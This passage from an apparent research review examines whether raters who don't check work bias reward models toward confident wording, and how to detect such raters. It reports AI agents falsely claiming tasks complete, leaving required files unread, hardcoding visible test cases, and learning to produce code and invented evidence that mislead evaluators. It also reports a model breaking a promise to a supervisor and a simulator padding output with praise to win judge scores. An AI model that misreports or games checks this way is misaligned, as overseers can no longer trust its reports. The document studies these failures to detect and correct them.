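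These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 53% in the human labels. A rater who prefers plain wording 53% of the time has a weak and inconsistent lean, but a reward model that learns this lean perfectly will score the plain version about 0.12 points higher in every pair that is otherwise equal. An audit of a reward model should therefore record the size of the score gap as well as which version wins. Comparing correct hedged answers with wrong plain ones is more informative, because it shows that the gap is often large enough to outweigh correctness.

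The audit should also use complete outputs, because testing opening phrases alone can overstate the preference. Zhou and colleagues tested the same DeBERTa model on opening phrases with no answer attached. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged would predict a preference for the plain version more than 99% of the time. Fein and colleagues tested full answers and found that, on questions the model got right, it scored the plain right answer above the hedged one between 64% and 79% of the time.

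Neither study traces this preference to careless human raters. Fein and colleagues tested finished reward models, whose preferences could also come from AI-generated training data or from the language models they were built on. To find the source, a developer would have to use the same outputs to audit the raters and then the reward model trained on their labels.

### Correcting a reward model

Leng and colleagues propose two remedies, both for use with PPO, a common algorithm for training a model against a reward. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on answers with confidence scores attached, so that it learns to score high confidence above low confidence when an answer was labeled better, and the reverse when it was labeled worse.

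The other remedy, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training:

adjusted reward = r + w(r − m)(s − ½)

Here r is the score of the answer with its confidence statement removed, m is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Leng and colleagues set the weight w to 2. An answer that scores one point above average with a stated confidence of 90% gains 0.8 points. An answer that scores one point below average loses 0.8 points if the stated confidence is 90% and gains 0.8 if it is 10%.

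Both methods improved calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy, on two small language models and six datasets. On school mathematics, PPO-M reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 6.44 percentage points for Llama 3 8B, and accuracy rose by 2.73 points.

PPO-M and PPO-C can be used without knowing which answers are correct. This makes them easier to use, but it is a serious weakness if the labels came from raters who didn't check. PPO-M treats the chosen answer as the one that deserves confidence, and PPO-C does the same for any answer that scores above average. Both methods correct the reward for stated confidence but not the raters' mistakes, so if raters chose an answer because it looked finished, both would teach the model to be confident about work that looks finished.

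Fein and colleagues' remedy works inside the reward model. A reward model converts each output into a long list of numbers, h, and computes the score from that list. The researchers first averaged the lists for hedged answers and for plain answers, then took the difference between the two averages. Scaled to length one, that difference gives a direction, p, that roughly represents hedging. They then removed that direction from each output before the model computed its score:

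h′ = h − (p · h)p

The term p · h measures how far the output lies along the hedging direction. Subtracting it leaves the rest of the list unchanged. The developer needs some examples (500 for most of the datasets) but doesn't have to retrain the reward model.

The correction removed most of the penalty. The average accuracy lost by hedging the right answer fell to 1.8 points or less for every model, and two models did slightly better with the hedge. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 stayed at 70.1%. Afterward, the models still tended to score plain wording higher on questions they judged correctly, and mostly scored hedged wording higher on questions they got wrong.

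The same technique worked less well on explicit labels of low, medium or high confidence. The correlation between the preferred confidence level and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B. It fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, apparently because the correction removed useful information along with the bias. With half the correction, that model's correlation stayed at 0.35. The technique also failed on sycophancy, where reducing agreement with mistaken users also reduced agreement with users who were right, or brought other trade-offs.

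Correcting a reward model's bias can go too far, as happened with length. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models preferred correct solutions to mathematics problems over wrong ones when the correct solution was either normal or long-winded. The older DeBERTa model picked the normal correct solution 49.5% of the time and the long one 83.7% of the time. Developers had trained the newer models on data selected to remove this preference, and these models penalised length instead. AllenAI-Llama-8B picked the normal correct solution 81.2% of the time but the long one only 56.2%. Removing a direction for length raised the second figure to 75.5%.

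A developer could make the same mistake when correcting for confidence, and end up rewarding hedges on correct work. The audit should therefore include correct answers, so that it can detect a bias either for or against confidence. The length penalty could also lower the scores of verified outputs, because a report that lists what the agent tested is usually longer than "All done".

### Whether AI judges share the fault

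Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't necessarily remove the preference for confident answers. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* gave five language models a question, a reference answer and an answer to mark. Even with the reference answer, Llama 3 8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were plain, but only 47.8% when they contained a hedge. Llama 3 70B's acceptance rate fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%, and larger models were generally less sensitive to hedging.

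In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) tested whether AI judges could detect agents' false claims of success. In 9,876 simulated customer-service runs, agents failed 1,730 times, and 616 of those failures ended with a message that claimed success. Advani asked five AI models to judge whether the agents had completed their tasks, then measured the chance that a judge would rate a random false success as more likely to have failed than a random real success. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best combination of judge and instructions reached 0.64. A simple classifier based on word frequencies, trained on runs with known outcomes, reached 0.83, so the text contained useful clues that the judges weren't using.

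On a completion scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges scored runs that ended by claiming success 0.27 to 0.36 higher than runs that ended by admitting failure. The runs differed in other ways too, so wording may not account for the whole gap. A smaller test in Advani's appendix is closer to a proper paired-ending audit. GPT-4o rewrote the final messages of failed runs to claim success instead of admitting failure, while the record of the agent's actions stayed the same. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each wrongly changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs, about a quarter.

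The judges had other weaknesses too. Removing the final message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's result only from 0.58 to 0.64. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps, the agents wrote no closing message, yet the best judge reached only 0.54. The judges seemed to treat a long series of actions there as evidence that the agent had finished.

Advani's judges are well behind the best models of late 2026. The more recent *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* asked GPT-6 Astra to find false or unsupported claims in 419 work reports, using records of the work behind them. With a one-line request, the model scored about 80% on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports. With guidance on which kinds of claim to check and how, it scored 93%. The model, task and instructions all differ from Advani's, so any of them could explain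 the improvement over Advani's results. Still, the result gives developers a reason to ask AI judges whether the records support each claim, not only whether the task looks complete.

Training can exploit a judge's weakness even when the judge is an AI. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained a model to simulate how software responds to an agent's actions, and an AI judge scored each simulated response. The simulator began inserting phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its scores without making the simulation more accurate. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, and predicting software's responses is different from an agent reporting on its own work.

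The Qwen Team used three countermeasures:

- Automatic checks supplied a tenth of the reward, and wording couldn't influence them.
- The judge had to compare predictable content with the real response exactly, so added praise earned nothing there.
- The judge saw only the simulated response, so the simulator couldn't win points by praising itself in its reasoning.

Praise alone doesn't persuade every judge, though. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* cites a test in which persuasive text with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons. A confident ending is more dangerous when it follows real work that is plausible but incomplete.

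### Whether low effort causes the lean

Nearly all of these studies vary the text but not the rater's effort. They show that confident wording can earn approval the work doesn't deserve, but not that this preference is stronger among people who check less. The results for AI judges suggest that the preference doesn't depend on low effort. Llama 3 8B rejected correct answers that contained a hedge even though it had the reference answer.

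The closest test of the missing step is an older study unrelated to AI, in which Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) examined how people respond to confident advisers. When people could see how accurate the advisers had been, the confident but inaccurate ones lost credibility. When that information was unavailable or cost something to get, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate. People also made less effort to find out how accurate a confident adviser was. If raters behave the same way, a confident ending wins over those who don't check and makes the others less likely to check. But people choosing whose advice to follow have different incentives from paid raters working through a queue.

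*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) compared kinds of help for people checking factual claims. An AI's explanation and retrieved sources both improved accuracy, and the explanation took significantly less time to use. But when the explanation was wrong, people did worse than those who had no help. People can therefore accept a quick, persuasive explanation instead of checking. Because the experiment varied the material people had, it can't separate the effect of spending less time from the effect of reading a wrong explanation.

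*Bias in the Loop* tried to raise effort by paying the most accurate annotators a bonus, but this didn't seem to improve accuracy. Annotators who spent longer caught more errors, but they also changed more things that were already right. The study didn't vary how confident the suggestions sounded. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), a mathematical study of how to assess and motivate preference raters, makes the same coin-toss assumption as Cai and Li, so it can't show whether careless raters favour confidence.

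The random assignment suggested earlier for estimating v and q could settle the question if both groups of raters judged the same plain and hedged endings. Suppose that when the work is wrong, 65% of the raters who see only the message prefer the plain ending, compared with 30% of those who test the work. More checking should then reduce the problem. If the figure is 65% in both groups, the raters object to the hedge itself, and paying them to check more won't change that. The developer would have to change the rating instructions, for instance to give credit for an accurate warning.

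## Judging whether training on such labels changes what models do

A bias in the labels matters only if training on them changes what the model does. Testing this requires training the same model against different rewards and comparing the outputs. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) came closest to this test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to solve programming problems and another to answer questions about long passages, and had people judge outputs from before and after training.

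### Training a model against a shallow checker

The programming problems came from APPS, a collection with an average of 34 tests per problem. A program is correct if it passes all of them. Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they watched how people checked programs and designed a reward to imitate them. Their evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. The reward was 1 for any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests were the ones that most of the original model's programs passed.

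The imitation matched the human evaluators fairly well. Its verdicts correlated with theirs at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between the evaluators themselves. True correctness correlated less well with the evaluators' verdicts, at 0.49.

Under this reward, a program that passes two tests and fails the other 32 gets the same reward as one that passes all 34. Ten students with Python experience judged programs from the original and the trained model without knowing which model had written them. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. They approved the trained model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often, although those programs were hardly more likely to be correct. On problems that both models got wrong, the students approved 29.6% of the original model's programs and 47.9% of the trained model's.

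The trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, even though training had never used those tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and they contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first. Evaluators judged the programs without any closing message, so training had changed the programs themselves and not only how the model described them.

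Wen and colleagues also trained the model with a reward that required a program to pass every test. This time correctness improved, and false approval rose far less than under the shallow reward. The evaluators also became more confident and better calibrated. Because the two rewards differed only in how thoroughly they checked the program, the comparison is good evidence that shallow checking can teach a model to produce work that merely looks right.

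The experiment still differs considerably from the situation that worries developers now. Both models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024, and they wrote a single answer without opening files or running code. A much stronger model would get fewer of these problems wrong, but it might also be better at predicting what a rater will test. The shallow reward came from a program that simulated hurried raters and was shallow every time, whereas real labels come from a mix of raters who check and raters who don't. The sample was also small. Nine of the ten evaluators made more errors on the trained model's programs, a result that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

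### Whether low effort is to blame

The question-answering half of the experiment used real human labels, and its results are hard to explain by low effort alone. The model had to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argue for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it separately with two reward models. One had learned from people who judged such answers and arguments with no time limit and were told to do their best. The other had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users submit a request and pick the better of two models' answers.

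| Source of the reward | Rise in approval | False approval, before and after | Evaluators' errors, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two simplest tests (programming) | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Raters with no time limit (questions) | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Arena votes (questions) | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |

*Results from Wen and colleagues*

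The hurried arena votes did no more damage than labels from raters who had all the time they wanted, which suggests that hurry was not the main problem. False approval rose by 23.5 points with the arena votes and by 24.1 points with the untimed labels, and the evaluators' overall error rate also rose more with the untimed labels.

The comparison is rough, though. Each setup had only about 100 questions that both versions of the model got wrong. If the judgments were independent, the difference between the two rises could be off by about 19 points in either direction. The two sets of labels also differed in subject matter, size (8,525 against 38,716) and form, because raters judged single outputs for one set and compared pairs for the other. And a rater with unlimited time doesn't necessarily use it. The result suggests that lifting the time limit isn't enough, but it doesn't show that effort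 is irrelevant.

The benefit of careful checking can also be lost if the reward model doesn't receive the evidence the raters saw. Wen and colleagues list the first reward model's inputs as the question, the answer options, the chosen answer and the argument, but not the passage. (The list may be incomplete, because the passage isn't listed as an input to the answering model either, and that model sometimes quoted from it.) Without the passage, a reward model can't distinguish a real quotation from an invented one, however carefully the raters checked. It can learn only that raters tended to approve arguments containing quotations and figures. A developer who pays for careful checking should therefore give the reward model the same evidence as the raters.

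Both versions of the model invented evidence, but evaluators found the trained version's inventions more convincing, as one would expect from such a reward. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic figures, and the evaluator cited those figures as a reason for agreeing. Its arguments for wrong answers were also more consistent. The original model's arguments sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made them easy to reject.

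A drop in effort can't explain why the evaluators approved more wrong work from the trained model. They earned more for correct judgments, and Wen and colleagues had dropped candidates who agreed blindly with the model or tested programs carelessly. Those judging answers used their full three minutes for both versions of the model. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's output (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, yet they made more mistakes. Different people produced the training labels, so we can't infer from this how hard they worked.

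#### Unwilling, short of time, or unable

Some raters are unwilling to check the work, some can't, and others would check but run out of time. More time per item would help the last group, but a bonus for accuracy might not. The raters who can't check include those who lack the expertise or tools to find an error, as well as those who don't have the files.

Wen and colleagues' evaluators mostly lacked time or ability. A passage of 5,000 tokens is about 3,750 words, which takes around fifteen minutes to read at an ordinary pace, but the evaluators who were given passages had three minutes. The programming evaluators used 93% of their ten minutes, so they may have been short of time as well. But someone who writes five tests, sees all five pass and approves a wrong program did check it, with tests too weak to catch the error.

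This is a gap in the checking-rate model, which treats v, the chance that a rater who checks prefers the verified output, as fixed. Training can lower v by teaching the model to produce unverified work that passes the checks raters usually make. In the earlier example, v was 0.65, and verified work needed a checking rate of 57% to win most comparisons. If training lowered v to 0.55, the required rate would be 80%. If v fell to one half or below, verified work would not win most comparisons even if raters made the same kind of check every time. An estimate of v from before training may be too high afterwards, so developers should measure it again on the new model's outputs.

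### How common the behaviour is now

Today's agents report on the work they have done, unlike Wen and colleagues' models, and several studies from 2026 have counted how often those reports are wrong.

*Files that agents didn't open.* The earlier figure of 67.9% for runs in which agents left a required file unread comes from OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (September 2026) used it to test twelve models. Of the incomplete runs, 80.4% ended in a misleading report, which is 622 of all 1,140 runs. The agent explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything in 52.8% of the incomplete runs and didn't mention the gap in 27.5%. The criterion was lenient, since reading one distinctive line counted as opening a file. All the files fitted within the amount of text each model could handle at once.

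Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

The benchmark compares each report with the agent's own record, so it reliably shows that agents overclaim, but not why. The models misled in different ways. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed full coverage in 59% of its incomplete runs and admitted the gap in the rest, whereas Grok-4.6 made an explicit false claim in only 9.8% and didn't mention the gap in 65.9%. Different rating practices could produce this contrast, but so could many other differences in training, or the developers' own software in which each of these models ran. The researchers also made the tasks demanding on purpose, because simpler ones didn't reliably bring out the behaviour, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary work.

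In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (November 2026), Yang and colleagues sampled 435 reports from real coding sessions and compared them with the session records. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and two or more in 100 of those. The sessions came from developers who worked in public repositories and had agreed to share their logs, so the rate in private company projects could be higher or lower. The collection may also leave out abandoned sessions.

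The paper also measured what happened after a user challenged a false claim and the agent admitted it. Sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time, with a median time of 5.57 minutes. These times exclude the pauses before the user's replies. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 17.90% of messages in other sessions. A thumbs-up given when the agent's report arrived would reflect none of this, which is an argument for hindsight feedback.

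Yang and colleagues discuss the idea that current rewards favour completion over faithful reporting, but they treat it as a hypothesis to test in future training experiments. Their data contain finished reports but no information about the labels or rewards used to train the agents.

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents. The coding agents' records contradicted 6 of the 42 final reports on newly built agents and 3 of the 19 on attempts to improve existing ones. All nine claimed completion, and the researchers found no contradictions in reports that admitted partial failure. If the false statements were random slips, some should have understated the work, unless nearly all the agents claimed completion anyway. The pattern fits a reward for looking finished, but it can't show whether that reward came from a rater, an AI judge or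 an automatic test.

Part of the gap between looking finished and being finished can also arise during the task. In *AgentSWE*, the agents could see two example cases and get scores on them, while the researchers kept other cases hidden. Eleven builds scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples but averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. In one, the agent had written the two example cases into the program. No human rater judged these attempts while the agents were working, so an agent can fit its work to the checks it can see even when no careless rater is involved at that stage.

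*Questions without a right answer.* Handler and colleagues (May 2026) tested premature closure directly. They removed the correct option from medical exam questions and told five models that they could abstain. The models still chose a wrong answer about 70% of the time on average, ranging from 53% to 82% across models and two question sets. A prompt that encouraged abstaining lowered the average to 48%, so instructions can reduce the behaviour but leave much of it in place. OverclaimBench includes a newer model from each of the five models' developers.

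Handler and colleagues found an odder pattern with open-ended health questions. When a question lacked necessary context but didn't sound urgent, the models committed to an answer too early in 73% to 96% of cases. When a similar question did sound urgent, they did so in only 5% to 36%. A general tendency to answer confidently would have affected both kinds of question. The models seem to have learned to be careful when they see signs of danger, but not when information is merely missing. Handler and colleagues suggest that signs of danger may be better represented in training. They didn't examine rater effort, so low-effort rating is only one possible cause of this behavior.

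### Other causes that could produce the same behaviour

Several kinds of training could lead to the same false reports, and most of them don't involve a human rater.

| Possible cause | How it could encourage false reports of success | Does it need a human rater? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from people who don't check | Raters prefer the output that looks finished | Yes |
| AI judges | The judge gives credit for claims it hasn't verified | No |
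| Automatic tests | Training rewards a passing result and ignores what the report claims | No |
| No credit for abstaining | A guess may score, but "I don't know" never does | No |
| Imitation of human reports | The model copies reports that mostly announce finished work | No |
| Limits on length or cost | Long runs lose reward or get cut off, so stopping early pays | No |
| Training tasks that are too easy | Every claim of completion happens to be true, so training never penalises a false one | No |

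#### Automatic graders

According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, OpenAI attributed false claims that its o3 model made about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about its grader. They took intermediate versions of o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Including two opposing preferences matters because a model that learned only about the grader might reasonably infer that users wanted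 the same thing.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. Copies of an early version broke it 40% of the time if their documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 24% if the documents described it as rewarding honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78 during training. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report, showed a similar change.

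The 87% was close to the rate at which the late version broke its promise before training on any of the documents. Teaching it that completion was rewarded had little effect, while teaching it that honesty was rewarded had a large one. This is consistent with the model having already learned to expect rewards for completion.

This is stronger evidence about cause than a count of false reports, because Højmark and colleagues changed one thing and measured the effect. But the grader in their documents was automatic, so the result can't be attributed to careless people. The increase was also smaller or uncertain in two of their four main coding tests, and these versions of o3 were never released. If training does teach a model to follow its graders in general, the habit could carry over from automatically graded tasks to tasks that people rate, and careful human labels might not be enough to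 remove it.

Increasing the reward for honesty can also have side effects. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studied when automatically checked rewards teach a model to bluff, for instance by declaring a buggy program correct. One remedy is a larger reward for honest verdicts on buggy programs, but on code the study found almost no reward ratio that increased honesty from the start of training without also making the model call correct programs buggy.

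#### AI judges

*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a training run in which an AI judge scored answers against a written list of requirements. As training went on, the model wrote more often that its answers met the requirements, even when they lacked a required derivation or explanation. The judge could still give these answers high scores. To measure the effect, the researchers had another model regrade the flagged answers. They instructed it to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote the text that satisfied each requirement.

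The low-effort theory predicts the same behaviour, but here no human gave the scores. The behaviour appeared during training under a known reward, as it did with the Qwen Team's simulator, so its link to the reward is clearer than it would be in a survey of finished models.

#### No credit for abstaining

Kalai and colleagues argue that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing. When a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns zero. Guessing therefore scores higher on average whenever it has any chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses c points, guessing scores higher on average only when the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). That threshold is 50% for a one-point penalty and 75% for a three-point penalty.

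Handler and colleagues make the related point that medical benchmarks generally assume one of the options is correct and reward choosing it. This could explain why models still pick an answer when the correct one has been removed. It explains overclaiming by agents less well, because an agent that has skipped twelve files has a record of which files it opened and doesn't need to guess. Grading that gives no credit for partial work could still encourage overclaiming in a similar way, since admitting failure would score no higher than a false claim that the grader catches.

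#### Limits on length or cost

Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), describes working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large, difficult tasks. The models often stopped early, skipped the harder parts and reported success. Opus 4.5 tended to finish just before it ran out of context, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Opus 4.6 had five times as much context and tended to stop later, at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens out of a million. Greenblatt suggests that training may have penalised long outputs or cut them off, so the models learned to finish in time.

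A length limit is a plausible reason for stopping, but it doesn't explain the false report. An agent could stay within the limit just as well by stopping at the same point and listing what is missing. An experiment in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* supports treating early stopping and false reporting separately. In 1,200 further runs, the researchers either required agents to share the reading with helper agents or forbade it. Sharing the work led to more complete reviews, but it didn't make reports on the incomplete ones more honest. Agents with helpers still failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of those runs, depending on the model.

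#### Imitation and easy training tasks

Models first learn to write by imitating text, and people probably write more reports about finished work than about work they gave up on. A model could pick up the habit of reporting success from that text before anyone rates its outputs. Wen and colleagues' experiment gives some indirect support for this. Before reward training, their models had learned by imitating human arguments and programs, and evaluators approved between 29.6% and 46.7% of the models' wrong outputs. The question-answering model also invented evidence at that stage. Imitation can't explain the further rise of 18 to 24 points in false approval during reward training. A developer could measure how much imitation contributes to agents' reports by testing the same model before and after preference training.

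Easy training tasks could also be enough to cause false claims of completion, even if every label were accurate and every rater careful. If an agent always finishes its work during training, claiming completion and completing the task earn the same reward, so training can't teach the difference. The false claims would appear only later, on longer or more tedious jobs. In that case, the developer's mistake would be the choice of tasks.

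#### How much this leaves for raters

In Redwood Research's post, Greenblatt gives an explanation close to the low-effort theory. Greenblatt calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking" and thinks it comes mainly from how developers grade tasks that are hard to check. Human raters may do some of that grading and AI judges the rest. In one example, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they covered hadn't changed, and in its report the model described keeping the old functions as a deliberate choice for compatibility.

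Greenblatt also noticed that the models avoided testing a whole program from end to end and preferred narrow tests that were likely to pass. Greenblatt suggests this is because visible test failures had coincided with low rewards in training. If that is right, training has produced the worse outcome in the fourth link of the chain, in which a model both checks less and sounds more certain. But this is one person's experience with unusually demanding tasks, and Greenblatt calls the explanations guesses.

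To isolate the effect of raters' checking, a developer would have to train copies of one model on two sets of labels for the same outputs, one from raters who checked the work and one from raters who didn't. The automatic tests, AI judges and length limits would have to stay the same. The developer would then count how often each copy tests its own work and how often it overclaims. None of the experiments above does this. Wen and colleagues' comparison of checking with two tests and checking with all the tests comes closest, but it varies how thoroughly a program checks the work rather than how much effort a person puts in.

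Until someone runs that experiment, developers shouldn't expect better labels to solve the whole problem. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* reports that OpenAI reduced o3's false claims by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still falsely claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs and gave a misleading report in 93.6% of them. Nobody can say how much the training helped without a version of GPT-5.6 that lacked it. But teaching an agent to admit that a task is impossible may not teach it to admit that it didn't finish a task it could have completed.

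## Detecting raters who do not check

Developers can rarely watch a rater work, so they have to use records of the rater's actions and test items mixed in with ordinary ones to infer whether the rater checked. Some signals cost almost nothing because the rating tool already records them. Others use up paid judgments or take experts time to prepare. The table lists the signals roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

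| Signal | Whom it can identify | Whom it misses | Whom it may wrongly flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per item | Raters who answer before they could have read the outputs | Raters who leave the page open, or read without checking | Fast experts |
| Repeated choice of one position | Raters who keep clicking the same side | Raters who click at random or go by appearance | Raters who get many nearly equal pairs |
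| Files or tests never opened | Raters who judge an agent's work from its message | Raters who open files without reading them | Raters who check on their own computer |
| Repeated items | Raters who choose at random | Raters who always prefer the confident ending | People with honest but unstable views |
| Swapped order | Raters who choose by position | Raters who always prefer the confident ending | People torn between two similar outputs |
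| Instructed-response items ("choose B here") | Raters who don't read | Raters who read but don't check | Careful raters who slip once |
| Gold questions | Raters who get known answers wrong | Raters who go by appearance, if the right answer also looks better | Willing raters who lack the skill |

### Time, position and files opened

A minimum completion time can rule out people who couldn't have read the material. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers about collecting written answers from online workers. They excluded anyone who finished the survey in less than two minutes, which removed only six of 162 completed responses. The median respondent took 13.8 minutes.

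Stricter minimum times are riskier because an expert might spot a missing database column in ten seconds. A minimum based on the typical rater's time is useless if the typical rater doesn't check, so it makes more sense to start from how long it takes to open the files and run the program once. Eckman and colleagues note that prompts to slow down have worked in surveys without making people quit. But a rater can spend longer on an item without checking anything.

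Speed can also be a misleading sign of low effort. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a short survey about drones on two crowdwork platforms, Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), and recorded timing, clicks, copying and pasting. Of the 199 people who were able to paste text, they suspected 46 of using a chatbot. These 46 took a median of 606.5 seconds, compared with 372 for the rest. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and 41 of the suspects were on MTurk, so the platform may partly explain it. Still, a filter for fast answers wouldn't have singled out the suspects.

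If the rating tool shuffles which output appears on the left, a developer can easily test whether a rater is choosing by position. A careful rater should pick each side about half the time. A developer who flagged anyone who picked the same side at least 30 times in 40 would wrongly flag about 0.2% of careful raters. This assumes that position has no effect on careful raters, which may not hold when outputs are very similar. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a classic experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

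For agents' work, the most useful signal that is easy to collect is whether the rater opened the changed files or ran anything, because it comes closest to measuring the checking rate. The tool should record these specific actions because general activity is a poor guide. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected chatbot users clicked about as often as other people (71.8 times against 69.1). A rule based on how often people left the page classified 79.9% of people correctly, but assuming that nobody used a chatbot would have been right about 77% of the time.

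A missing record doesn't prove that a rater skipped the check. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting in another version of the survey, 13.7% of responses had no keystroke data, perhaps because participants had disabled the tracking script. A rater who tests code on a personal computer would also leave no record, despite having checked the work. Eckman and colleagues warn that collecting paradata can raise privacy concerns. Xu and Malkin addressed this by telling participants in advance what they would record.

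### Repeated items and swapped order

A developer can show a rater the same pair of outputs twice, some time apart, and see whether the choice changes. A rater who flips a coin will make the same choice both times half the time. A rater who picks the better output 90% of the time will do so 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). But on a close pair, a rater who prefers one output only 60% of the time will repeat their choice 52% of the time, almost the same as coin-flipping. Repeated pairs should therefore differ clearly in quality.

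Reversing the order the second time also exposes raters who choose by position, because someone who always clicks left will contradict themselves every time. Neither test exposes a rater who always prefers the confident ending, because that rater is consistent and will look more reliable than someone who weighs each pair carefully.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, use consistency to ask whether a rating reflects any real preference at all. They distinguish four types of response:

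- **Non-attitude:** the rater has no real preference and answers because the task requires an answer.
- **Constructed preference:** the rater forms a view on the spot, and it depends on what happens to stand out.
- **Measurement artefact:** the answer comes from confusion about the task or a fault in how it measures preferences.
- **Genuine preference:** the rater has a real view, though it may not be fully settled.

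Four proposed tests compare a rater's answers to the same item at different times, to the same item in different words, to the same pair in reverse order, and to different items that involve the same value. Inconsistency over time suggests a non-attitude, sensitivity to wording suggests a constructed preference, and sensitivity to order suggests satisficing. None of these tests can detect that raters understand "helpful" differently from one another if each rater is consistent.

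Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first two tests to existing datasets. In one dataset, a rater scored the same exchange of greetings three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which a rater had scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, relying partly on their own judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content.

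Inconsistent ratings don't prove low effort. One rater scored the same AI answer 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The answer was neutral about whether a celebrity was a good role model, which could seem balanced or evasive, so someone could read it carefully both times and still change their mind. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks.

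Removing inconsistent raters can still change the results a lot. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful various requests were, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. According to the body of the paper, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores averaging 13.19 points higher than the other half. The abstract presents a shift of over 13 points as the effect of filtering, but if both halves supplied equal numbers of ratings, dropping the less consistent half would move the average by about 6.6 points.

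The more consistent raters were not necessarily more careful. Someone who rates every request 100 without reading it is perfectly consistent and very strict. Even honest raters have less room to vary if they score near the top of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by consistency produces better reward models.

### Attention checks

Surveys often include instructed-response items, which tell people which answer to choose, such as "Choose yellow below." Eckman and colleagues hadn't seen any in labelling tasks. A rating tool could hide the instruction "choose B for this item" inside one of the outputs. This would expose raters who read nothing, but not those who read the outputs and still miss factual errors, as most of the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study did.

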